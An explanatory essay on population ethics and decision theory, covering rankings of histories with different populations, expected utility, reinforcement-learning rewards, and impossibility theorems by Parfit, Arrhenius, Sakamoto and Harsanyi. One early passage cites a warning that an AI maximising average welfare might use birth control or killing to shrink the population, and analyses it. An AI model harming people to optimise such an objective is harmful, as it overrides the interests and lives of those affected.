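# How decision-theoretic agents should rank outcomes with different populations and histories

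## What an agent has to rank, and how its preferences are represented

Population axiology is the part of ethics that ranks states of affairs from better to worse when they differ in who ever lives or in how many people do. Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a government, a machine) should choose when it cannot be certain what its choice will lead to. An agent needs both when its choice affects who will be born. It has to rank complete histories, each with its own set of people, and extend that ranking to gambles between them.

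Such choices are ordinary. Broome notes in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996) that a country's tax structure affects how easily a couple can find a home, and so when they have children. In *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) discuss an example from the economist Angus Deaton. China's Great Leap Forward of 1958–1961 starved around thirty-five million people to death and prevented perhaps forty million births. Economists have tools for valuing the loss from the deaths, but those tools don't settle whether the prevented births also count as a loss.

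### Why a fixed list of people fails

The usual tools compare policies person by person. If one policy is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody, it is the better policy. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, and it is attractive because nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But this comparison only works if the same people exist under both policies, and they rarely do. If your parents had conceived a few moments later, a different sperm and egg would have met and somebody else would have been born. Kuruc and colleagues point out that a large fiscal stimulus shifts the timing of enough conceptions to eventually change the entire set of future citizens. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

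One repair is to compare two outcomes only for the people who live in both. Take three possible people, with the welfare levels that Kuruc and colleagues use to test the idea (a dash means that the person never exists):

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | – |
| Q | 9 | – | 9 |
| R | – | 11 | 0 |

Only Ann lives in both P and Q, and she is better off in P. Only Cara lives in both Q and R, and she is better off in Q. Only Ben lives in both R and P, and he is better off in R. If an agent compares each pair of outcomes by the welfare of the people who live in both, it prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. These preferences form a cycle, so they don't rank the three outcomes.

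The other repair assigns a welfare number to non-existence, so that a person with a good life gains by being born. Almost any change of policy then harms the people who would have existed without it, so hardly any outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other. Under either repair, the agent has to compare the welfare of different people, which the Pareto method let it avoid.

Habits from ranking outcomes with a fixed population mislead when the population varies. While the same people exist in every outcome, maximising total welfare, maximising average welfare and maximising the welfare of those who exist in every outcome all produce the same ranking. But adding one person whose life is good but below average, while leaving everyone else as they were, raises total welfare, lowers average welfare and doesn't change the welfare of those who exist in every outcome.

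### Histories, lifetime welfare and the zero point

An agent has to rank histories. A history, or outcome, is a complete course of events, including everyone who ever lives and how well each life goes. In *Population axiology*, Greaves calls such states of affairs timeless because they run from the remote past to the remote future.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which asks what a transformative AI might maximise, warns that an AI devoted to average welfare would prefer a small population and might use anything from birth control to killing to get one. The warning about killing fits an average over the people alive at one moment. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, a woman killed at thirty is still included, and her death probably lowers her lifetime welfare. Killing could still raise this timeless average by preventing the births of badly-off people, but not by removing its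 victims from the count.

For each history $x$, Broome writes $w_i(x)$ for the lifetime welfare of person $i$, and puts $\Omega$ in its place if $i$ never lives in $x$. The list $(w_1(x), w_2(x), \ldots)$ then records both who exists and how well they fare. $\Omega$ only marks absence, so it is not zero and does not enter into sums.

Lifetime welfare is a single number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. It can reflect more than the person's feelings. Broome, for example, counts unjust treatment as a loss of well-being even for someone who feels no resentment. But he makes the strong assumption that differences in welfare have definite sizes that can be compared between people.

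Greaves reports that the general practice is to assign zero wellbeing to a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Broome instead sets zero at a life spent entirely in a coma, and allows that the line between good and bad lives may fall elsewhere. Moving the zero doesn't affect the ranking when the population is fixed, because every total changes by the same amount, but it can reverse a ranking when populations differ in size.

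A social value function gives higher numbers to better histories. On the total view, a history's number is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people who ever live. Broome assumes such a function exists through most of his paper, but he doubts that one does if infinitely many people may live. The populations below are all finite.

### Three worlds

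Three small worlds bring out most of the disagreements.

| World | Who lives, and how well | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Going from A to A+ benefits all ten original people and adds only lives worth living. Going from A+ to Z raises the total and makes everyone equally well off. Yet many people recoil from preferring Z to A. Their reaction is the source of the charge, known as the repugnant conclusion, that the total view would give up any population of excellent lives for a large enough population of lives barely worth living.

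Ranked by total from best to worst, the worlds are Z, A+, A. Ranked by average, they are A, Z, A+. Now suppose zero was in the wrong place, and a life has to reach 2.5 on the old scale to be worth living. Subtracting 2.5 from every life gives totals of 975 for A, −500 for A+ and 500 for Z, so A now ranks first. The averages all fall by 2.5, so their order stays the same. Anyone who ranks by totals therefore has to explain where zero lies, which ranking by averages doesn't require.

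### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives

An agent usually chooses an action that could lead to any of several histories, each with some probability. Decision theorists call this probability distribution a lottery. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states these axioms for lotteries over whole histories of what an agent observes and does, and they apply directly to lotteries over histories of the world too.

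Completeness requires the agent to rank one of any two lotteries at least as high as the other. An agent can satisfy this axiom by being indifferent between them, but not by having no view. Transitivity requires that if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. The circular ranking of P, Q and R violates transitivity.

Independence says that an agent's preference between L and M should not change when each is mixed with N in the same proportion. If a coin toss gives the agent N on heads and its choice of L or M on tails, the choice makes no difference on heads, so the agent should choose L exactly when it prefers L to M on their own. Continuity says that when M ranks between L and N, the agent is indifferent, for some probability, between getting M for certain and a gamble that gives L with that probability and N otherwise.

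An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents its preferences, in the sense that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of history $h_i$. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. (This zero is a mere convention, unlike the zero of lifetime welfare.)

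The proof builds the utility function from the agent's choices. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the break-even probability that continuity guarantees. An agent that maximises expected total welfare assigns 1 to Z and 0 to A. It is indifferent between A+ and a fair coin toss between A and Z, so A+ gets 0.5. An agent that maximises expected average welfare assigns 1 to A, 0 to A+ and 1/98 to Z. It would give up a certain Z for a gamble that yields A with any probability above 1/98 (slightly over 1%) and A+ otherwise.

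Both agents satisfy the four axioms. A third agent also satisfies them if it ranks the three worlds by their totals but gives A+ a utility of 0.9, meaning it won't give up a certain A+ for a gamble between Z and A unless Z is at least 90% likely. This agent ranks histories in the same order as the first agent but disagrees about which gambles are worth taking. A social value function determines only the order of histories, while a utility function also determines the agent's attitude to risk.

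The theorem lets utility be any function of whole histories. It does not require the agent to add up welfare, average it or care about it at all, and it places no requirements on how the agent treats time. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe an agent that can reach the same state by two routes and must then choose between two endings. Under the four axioms alone, it may prefer the first ending after one route and the second after the other, in which case it needs to know which route it took to choose between them. The axioms also allow an agent to give weight to the welfare of the dead or to ignore it.

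Not all philosophers accept the axioms as requirements of rationality, either. Many think that rationality constrains the judgments an agent holds but doesn't require it to have a judgment about every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in replacing completeness with a weaker requirement, that the agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement. Bowling and colleagues note that independence also met with scepticism early on, though they find it persuasive once explained.

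*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes an advantage of expected utility theory: it separates what the designer wants from how the environment works. Someone building a learning machine can therefore rank outcomes without knowing which actions bring them about.

### One number for a history, or a reward at every step

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually represents goals with a reward function instead. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to this transition. A policy is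 the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

The run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Computer scientists use "value function" for the expected return from a given state onward under a given policy, whereas a social value function scores the whole history. If each step is a year and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward a century away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, so a designer who uses welfare as the reward makes the ranking depend on when people live.

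The alternative is to assign a single number to the entire trajectory, which need not break down into rewards for each step. Such functions can capture goals that step-by-step rewards miss, but Subramani and colleagues consider them generally intractable to optimise. A reward at each step gives the agent feedback to learn from along the way.

Turning the single number into a stream of rewards is easy if the rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues let the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ be the change it makes in utility:

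$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Add these changes up without discounting and everything cancels except the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty one.

An agent could be rewarded by the change in average welfare as each life in world A+ ends. If the ten people at 101 come first, the next life, at 1, lowers the average from 101 to about 91.9, a reward of roughly −9.1. The last of the 990 lives at 1 lowers it by only 0.001. These two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but the agent's penalty for the first is about nine thousand times as large as its penalty for the last.

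To compute such a reward, the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, needs a record of the past. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and, in the formula for the return, on the next state), so some goals cannot be expressed this way unless the state includes that record. A trajectory also begins only when the agent starts to act, whereas a history begins with the first people, most of whom may have died long before then.

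### Past events, menus and the order of comparison

"Path-dependent" is an ambiguous term, because it can mean that a ranking depends on what has already happened, on which other options are available, or on the order in which the agent compares its options. An agent's ranking may depend on any one of these without depending on the others.

Suppose everyone in A has lived and died, and an agent that ranks histories by average welfare can create one more person, whose welfare would be 50. This would lower the average over the whole history from 100 to about 95.5, so the agent declines. If the people of Z had lived and died instead, the same new life would raise the average from 3 to about 3.05, and the agent would create it. The agent ranks whole histories the same way in both cases, but its ranking of the futures still open to it depends on the past.

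Broome gives a case in which whether an option is acceptable depends on what else is available. A couple, each with welfare 1, can have no child, have a child who will live at 2, or have the same child but give her a life at 1. Broome thinks most people intuitively judge that it does not matter morally whether the couple have the child, but that if they do, they should make her as well off as they can. So when all three options are available, giving her a life at 1 is wrong. If the life at 2 is not available, having the child at 1 is as acceptable as having none, even though the past is the same. No single transitive ranking fits this pattern, because the childless option would tie with both of the others, and they would then have to tie with each other.

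The order of comparison is the subject of Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. Suppose an agent splits its options into groups, chooses from each group, and then chooses among the winners. Path Independence requires that the final choice be the same however the agent made the split. If $C(S)$ stands for what the agent chooses from a set $S$, then for any two sets

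$$C(S \cup T) = C(C(S) \cup C(T))$$

The path in the name is a sequence of comparisons and has nothing to do with the course of events.

An agent that compares P, Q and R in pairs, considering only the people who live in both, fails the condition badly. If it compares P with Q first, P wins and then loses to R. If it compares Q with R first, Q wins and then loses to P. If it compares R with P first, R wins and then loses to Q. The order of the comparisons therefore determines the outcome, even though the agent's verdict on each pair doesn't depend on which other options are available.

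Broome's couple, by contrast, pass the test. However they split their three options, the last round leaves them with no child or the child at 2, so their choice depends on which options are available and not on the order. The agent that ranks by average welfare also passes, since it has one fixed ranking of whole histories, but it needs to know who lived before to decide whether to create the next person.

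## Why no complete ranking of populations meets every plausible condition

An agent with one fixed ranking of whole histories won't cycle as in the example of P, Q and R, but it still has to choose that ranking. One natural way is to list conditions that any decent ranking should meet and look for a ranking that meets them all. For several short lists of such conditions, philosophers and economists have proved that no ranking meets every condition on the list, even though each one is hard to deny.

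### Parfit's paradox

Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he stated it for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives. He found it unacceptable. Gustaf Arrhenius writes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that most philosophers seem to agree.

Rejecting the total view does not solve the problem, because the same conclusion follows from judgments that don't involve adding up welfare. The three earlier worlds are enough to show this. The table adds a fourth, Y, which is used in the proof below.

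| World | Who lives, and how well | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Y | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Suppose extra people come into existence with lives worth living, and nobody else gains or loses. Parfit called this a mere addition, and it is hard to see how it could make things worse. The case for ranking A+ above A seems stronger still, because the original ten people also gain a point each. Z then seems better than A+, because it distributes welfare equally and has a higher total and average, yet A seems better than Z. These three judgments form a cycle, known as the mere addition paradox. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) presents the version in which the original people gain, and shows that a similar clash arises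 without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

The step from A+ to Z is a weak point in the paradox, because comparing averages relies on Broome's assumption that differences in welfare have definite sizes. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, reports that the philosopher James Griffin proposed to escape the paradox by denying that assumption.

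### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Arrhenius ruled out that escape with a theorem whose conditions mention only higher and lower welfare, never totals or averages. Eckersley (2019) states the four conditions in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which concludes from such theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have strict utility functions. All four conditions assume that the populations differ only in welfare and size.

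- Quality: there is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, whatever its size.
- Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any number of people at a high level, a lower level for the worst off, and any level in between. There is some larger number of worst-off people such that putting everybody at the in-between level is at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
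- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Let 100 count as very high welfare and 1, 2 and 3 as very low, and let A be the population whose existence Quality guarantees. Assume that 990 worst-off people are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply. The proof then has four steps, which compare the four worlds in a cycle.

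1. A+ is at least as good as A, by Dominance Addition. The ten people in A rise from 100 to 101, and the 990 newcomers have positive welfare.
2. Y is at least as good as A+, by Inequality Aversion. The ten best off fall from 101 to 2, the 990 worst off rise from 1 to 2, and everyone ends up equal.
3. Z is better than Y, by Egalitarian Dominance. Both contain 1,000 people, and everyone in Z has 3 where everyone in Y has 2.
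4. A is at least as good as Z, by Quality.

With $\succ$ for "better than" and $\succsim$ for "at least as good as", the steps read

$$A \succsim Z \succ Y \succsim A^+ \succsim A$$

By transitivity, A is better than itself, which is impossible. So no ranking of populations meets all four conditions.

The argument includes world Y because the step from Y to Z is a strict improvement, which prevents the agent from ranking A, A+ and Z as equally good. Inequality Aversion also implies directly that Z is at least as good as A+, but without Y, each step would require only that the next world be at least as good as the last, and the agent could meet that requirement by ranking all three as equal.

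The example depends on the assumption about 990 people, but the theorem does not. In moving from A+ to Y, ten people lose 99 points each and 990 people gain one point each, so the total stays at 2,000. Someone who gives extra weight to the best off may say that 990 small gains are too few. Arrhenius describes a theory on which a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10, so that a point lost at the top counts a hundred times as much as a point gained at the bottom. With that weighting, the example needs 99,000 newcomers instead of 990. Y and Z then contain 99,010 people each, and every step still holds. Under Quality, A is at least as good as *any* population at a very low level, including this larger Z. The proof works because Quality fixes A before Inequality Aversion sets the number of newcomers, so that number can be as large as necessary.

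The contradiction doesn't depend on completeness either. Suppose the agent has no view about some pairs of populations, and weaken Dominance Addition to the claim that A+ is not worse than A. By the other three steps, A is at least as good as Z, Z is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as A+. So A+ is worse than A, which contradicts even the weakened Dominance Addition. Leaving gaps in the ranking therefore avoids the contradiction only if the agent fails to rank a pair that one of the conditions requires it to rank.

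An agent can still have a complete ranking and maximise a utility function, but any such agent violates at least one of the four conditions. An agent that ranks by totals puts Z first and A last, so it violates Quality. An agent that ranks by averages puts A+ far below A, so it violates Dominance Addition. An agent that ranks worlds only by their best-off person, a rule called maximax, prefers A+ to Y no matter how many people live at 1, so it violates Inequality Aversion. An agent that counts all populations as equally good meets every condition except Egalitarian Dominance.

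### Removing the disputed conditions

Critics have attacked Dominance Addition more than any other condition. In his 1999 paper, Arrhenius replaces it with a condition he calls Non-Sadism, under which adding people with positive welfare is always at least as good as adding people with negative welfare. Violating Non-Sadism means accepting the sadistic conclusion. Non-Sadism does not imply that adding people is ever better than adding nobody.

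His proof is short, and it also runs in a circle. The numbers here are made up to fit his steps.

| World | Who lives, and how well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 people at 100, and one at −1 |
| 2 | 10 people at 100, and 11 at 3 |
| 3 | 1,980 people at 3 |
| 4 | 1,980 people at 2 |
| 5 | 20 people at 100, and 1,960 at 1 |

Moving from World 1 to World 2 lowers ten people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living and raises one person from just below zero to just above it. Under a condition called Non-Extreme Priority, if enough people suffer such a loss, the one person's gain does not outweigh it. Assuming that ten people are enough, World 1 is at least as good as World 2.

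World 2 is at least as good as World 3 by a variant of Quality, which says that, given eleven people at 3, adding ten excellent lives is at least as good as adding 1,969 more lives at 3. World 3 is better than World 4 by Egalitarian Dominance, and World 4 is at least as good as World 5 by Inequality Aversion. Worlds 5 and 1 contain the same twenty people at 100, but World 5 adds 1,960 people with lives worth living, while World 1 adds one person whose life is worse than nothing. World 5 is therefore at least as good as World 1 by Non-Sadism, which makes World 1 better than itself.

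A stronger theorem came with Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. It keeps Egalitarian Dominance and has four other conditions.

Weak Quality Addition replaces Quality. It requires that, whatever population already exists, there is some group of excellent lives and some number of lives of terrible suffering such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the suffering lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. A person can accept the repugnant conclusion, as several philosophers do, and still find this condition compelling. Rejecting it comes close to accepting what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, on which a world of excellent lives is worse than some world with as much misery as you like, provided that enough people there have lives just above zero. The total view implies this too. If a world has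 1,000 people at −100, their suffering totals −100,000, so adding more than 101,000 lives at 1 gives that world a higher total than the ten people of A.

Non-Elitism, which replaces Inequality Aversion, concerns cases where one of the best-off people loses only slightly and some number of the worst off rise to the level that person falls to. Under this condition, if someone drops from welfare level 101 to 100 while enough people rise from 1 to 100, the result is at least as good as before. Arrhenius notes that repeated steps like this add up to Inequality Aversion, so anyone who rejects the larger transfer must reject at least one of the small ones.

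Weak Non-Sadism requires that there is some addition of bad lives, possibly of very many extremely miserable lives, that is no better than adding any number of people with lives worth living. General Non-Extreme Priority holds that raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives makes up for a slight loss to one other person, whatever that person's welfare level.

Parfit's paradox relied on mere addition, comparisons of averages and a ban on the repugnant conclusion, each of which some respectable philosophers deny. The 2011 theorem needs none of them. It also doesn't assume that every two populations, or even every two lives, are comparable. Its only structural assumption is that a finite number of slight worsenings leads from an excellent life to one barely worth living. If no series of slight losses could cross the gap between some lives and others, the steps in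 Non-Elitism would never add up to a large transfer. Arrhenius cites challenges to this assumption by Thomas and Carlson, but he finds it hard to deny because shortening a life by a minute or two, or adding a small pain, already counts as a slight worsening.

### Avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions together

These theorems left many economists with the impression that any ranking has to imply either the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic one. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a complete and transitive ranking that implies neither. It also keeps four axioms that economists regard as standard:

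- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.
- Strong Pareto: with the same people, a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody is an improvement.
- Pigou–Dalton transfer: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the receiver the better off of the two, does not make things worse.
- Extended continuity: if each population in a sequence of equal-sized populations is at least as good as X, and their welfare levels approach a limit, the population at the limit is at least as good as X too. The same goes for "at most as good as".

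Let $w_i$ be the welfare of person $i$ in a population of $n$ people. The population's value is

$$V = f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(w_i)\Big) + \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max(w_i, 0)\Big)^{1/n}$$

The function $g$ is increasing and concave, with $g(0) = 0$, and $f$ is increasing and bounded above. The second term is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, and it is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or negative.

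For example, let $g(w) = w$ and $f(s) = s/(1+|s|)$, which stays below 1. World A then scores about 101.0, Z about 4.0 and A+ about 2.05. Adding people at level 3 to Z brings its first term closer to 1 but leaves its geometric mean at 3, so no population at that level can reach 4, which is far below A's score. The formula therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding bad lives gives a lower sum than adding good ones and reduces the geometric mean to zero.

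But the scores also put A+ far below A, so the ranking violates Dominance Addition. In an extreme case, adding one person at exactly zero to world A reduces the geometric mean to zero and the score from 101 to just under 1. The score stays below 1 even if the other ten people are raised to a million each. A world with one inhabitant, living at 1, ranks higher, with a score of 1.5. Sakamoto gives the example of a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people that a single life at zero ruins, and he calls the ranking unacceptable.

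He then looks for the conditions that bring the impossibility back. One says that for any population with positive welfare, some sufficient improvement in those people's lives can make up for adding one person at zero. Together with the other axioms, this implies the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that raising the ten people in A to 200 is enough to offset one newcomer at zero. Once that newcomer is there, a continuous ranking that avoids the sadistic conclusion has to treat further lives at exactly zero as making no difference, because lives just above zero and lives just below it both approach zero. The agent can therefore add 1,999,989 more lives at zero. Sharing the welfare out equally does not make things worse, and it leaves two million people at 0.001. Raising them all slightly above 0.001 makes the result better than A.

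This argument fails without continuity. Sakamoto gives a ranking that violates continuity, satisfies the modest condition and avoids both conclusions. However, it implies that adding one person with very slightly negative welfare outweighs any amount of happiness.

The other condition that leads back to impossibility is separability, which says that people who are the same in two histories do not affect how those histories are ranked. Sakamoto shows that separability is equivalent to a strict ban on a broader form of the sadistic conclusion, in which adding a better group to a population can fail to be better than adding a worse one. If even one population has a critical level, a welfare level at which adding a person leaves things exactly as good as before, separability implies that every population has the same critical level. The agent can then take any population, add people at the critical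 level without changing its value, and equalise everyone's welfare. As the number of people added grows, the average approaches the critical level. So for every population, however well off, there is a better one in which nobody is more than slightly above the critical level.

This is the weak repugnant conclusion. Its plausibility depends on where the critical level lies, but raising the level creates a different problem. If the level is 50, then one person at 50 is better than a billion people at 49. Sakamoto concludes that acceptable rankings either keep separability and accept the weak repugnant conclusion or give up separability to avoid it.

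### How much weight the conditions can bear

Greaves observes that each of these theorems includes a ban on the repugnant conclusion or something close to it. The total view violates none of the other conditions, so anyone willing to accept the conclusion in all its forms can avoid the impossibility in every theorem by adopting that view. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, among others, argue that our revulsion at the conclusion comes from bias and deserves little trust.

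In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and many other population ethicists published a joint statement on how much weight the repugnant conclusion should carry. As Sakamoto summarises it, avoiding the conclusion should not be the main and exclusive objective in the search for an acceptable theory. Someone can follow this advice about method and still think the conclusion false. But following it means not rejecting a ranking just because it puts Z above A, and weighing Quality on equal terms with the other three conditions.

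The intuition against Z also depends on how one imagines the lives in it. Parfit distinguished a drab Z, where nothing bad happens and the only pleasures are things like muzak and potatoes, from a roller-coaster Z, where wonderful experiences barely outweigh terrible ones. He also imagined a Z in which people live only as long as some flowers bloom, which he found much less repugnant. Arrhenius shows that an agent can't accept the conclusion for some of these versions and reject it for drab lives. Suppose an agent agrees that some roller-coaster Z is better than A, and consider a drab Z of the same size in which everyone is equally well off and slightly better off than anyone in the roller-coaster Z. The drab Z is better than the roller-coaster Z by Egalitarian Dominance, so it is better than A by transitivity.

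Dominance Addition has more serious critics. A mere addition can create great inequality in a world that had none, and an egalitarian may count this as a loss. Arrhenius's chapter *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* contrasts that view with Parfit's view that inequality doesn't make an outcome worse when it arises only because extra people exist. But even Parfit told Arrhenius privately that he had doubts about mere additions in which the new people are much worse off than everyone else. The objection is weaker against the step from A to A+, because all ten original people benefit. It still has some force, because each of them gains only one point while the step creates a gap of a hundred points.

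An agent that rejects Dominance Addition still faces another argument for ranking Z above A. Suppose that adding enough people can always outweigh a slight drop in everyone's welfare. Then a population of ten people at 100 is worse than some larger population at 99, which is worse than some still larger one at 98, and so on. Ninety-seven such steps lead from 100 down to 3, and none of them adds a badly-off group to a happy one. An agent that ranks A above Z must say at which step more people stop being worth a slight loss, and any particular answer looks arbitrary.

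Some critics doubt that the conditions are compelling. Knutsson (2024) holds that no amount of happiness can make up for another person's misery, and that the best possible population is an empty one. He points out that four of Arrhenius's six theorems assume that gains for people who are already well off can counterbalance someone else's negative welfare. The comparison of World 1 with World 2 is an example. Knutsson would say that lifting the one person out of misery matters more than the ten excellent lives, so the cycle doesn't arise. The other two theorems compare higher with lower positive welfare, and they don't trouble him because he denies that positive welfare exists.

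His position is consistent, so the theorems can't refute it, but it is demanding. An agent that adopts it would never regard creating a happy person as an improvement, and would prefer an empty world to A if even one of the ten suffered a little. Few authors in the field accept this. Knutsson suspects that this is partly self-selection, because people who find population ethics unsolved are more likely to spend a career publishing on it, but he hasn't measured the effect. Arrhenius's remark that most philosophers seem to reject the repugnant conclusion is also an impression.

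Egalitarian Dominance is the one condition that nearly everyone accepts. Arrhenius considers it as uncontroversial as any claim in the field. His example of a rule that violates it ranks all populations as equally good, and nobody defends that rule. The theories that are taken seriously give up a different condition.

| Escape | Condition it gives up | What the agent must then accept |
|---|---|---|
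| Rank by total welfare | Quality, and Weak Quality Addition | Z is better than A |
| Rank by average welfare | Dominance Addition, and Weak Non-Sadism | A+ is worse than A |
| Use Sakamoto's formula | Dominance Addition | one life at zero can ruin any utopia |
| Rank by the best-off person | Inequality Aversion, and Non-Elitism | no number of small gains outweighs a loss at the top |
| Never let happiness offset misery | General Non-Extreme Priority | no world is better than an empty one |
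| Deny that welfare comes in small steps | the structural assumption behind the 2011 theorem | some gaps between lives cannot be crossed by slight losses |
| Leave some pairs unranked | at least two conditions, which then hold only in a weakened form, as Eckersley proves | no verdict on some choices |

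## The additive view: sum welfare over people and take the expectation

The total view gives up Quality, which many people see as a serious drawback, but it is supported by an argument whose premises do not involve adding. Economists have proved that if an agent's choices under risk meet a few modest-looking conditions, it must rank populations by a sum with one term for each person, and rank gambles by the expected value of that sum. This is the additive view, which covers the total view and also versions that rescale each person's welfare before adding, or that count only welfare above some level.

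### Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a fixed group of people and an agent, usually called society, that chooses on their behalf. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do society's. One condition, Pareto indifference, connects them: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives a modern proof that this condition holds exactly when society's utility $v$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities $u_i$, plus a constant:

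$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i(x) + b$$

If society also prefers any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights $a_i$ can all be positive.

Two coin tosses show where the sum comes from.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Apart | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Ann has an even chance of getting 1 in both lotteries, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so society must be indifferent as well. Since society maximises expected utility,

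$$\tfrac12 v(1,1) + \tfrac12 v(0,0) = \tfrac12 v(1,0) + \tfrac12 v(0,1)$$

The zero of a utility function is a convention, so we can set $v(0,0) = 0$. Then $v(1,1) = v(1,0) + v(0,1)$. The same reasoning works for any other levels, so society's utility is the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. When a lottery affects only Ann, society is indifferent whenever she is, so her part is her own utility function multiplied by a constant, her weight.

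Hosoya's proof doesn't require Ann's and Bob's fortunes to vary separately like this. If a shift of probability between outcomes leaves every individual's expected utility unchanged, then by Pareto indifference it leaves society's expected utility unchanged too. The weighted sum follows by a short linear algebra argument.

Egalitarians reject the step that the coin tosses illustrate. The economist Roger Myerson used this pair of lotteries in 1981 as an objection to utilitarianism. Someone who cares about equality may prefer Together, because it guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal, while Apart guarantees that they don't. Peter Diamond had attacked a different assumption, independence, in 1967. Suppose society thinks it equally good for Ann alone or Bob alone to get a prize. Independence then implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving the prize to Ann, even though only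 the toss gives Bob a chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites Diamond's paper as part of the enormous discussion of equity and ethical meaning that the theorem provoked.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not fix the weights, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out. Ann's utility function has no natural unit, so doubling it and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum the same. One proposal, relative utilitarianism, rescales everybody's utility to run from 0 to 1 and weights people equally, as in range voting, where voters score each candidate between 0 and 1. But then someone with little at stake counts as much as someone with a lot at stake. To get from a weighted sum to total welfare, an agent needs Broome's assumption that differences in welfare can be compared between people.

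### Whose attitude to risk?

Hosoya argues that Pareto indifference is much stronger than it looks. Suppose that only Ann's income is at stake, and that she is indifferent between a certain 36 and a coin toss between 0 and 144. Pareto indifference then requires society to be indifferent too, so society must be exactly as cautious about each person's income as that person is. Hosoya objects that people are usually more cautious when they act for others than when they act for themselves, and the condition forbids any extra caution.

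In 1975, Harsanyi replied to Diamond and Amartya Sen that people who act for others should, if anything, follow higher standards of rationality. Sen answered that he did not believe a higher standard meant following the independence axiom. Hosoya agrees with Sen and takes a higher standard to mean greater aversion to risk.

Harsanyi's reply supports expected utility for society, but it gives no reason for society to be as cautious as Ann. A better argument for matching her caution is that if Ann alone is affected and wants the gamble, a more cautious society gives her something she likes less and benefits nobody. This argument is good when Ann can be asked, but weaker for people who may never be born, since nobody knows what risks they would want to run.

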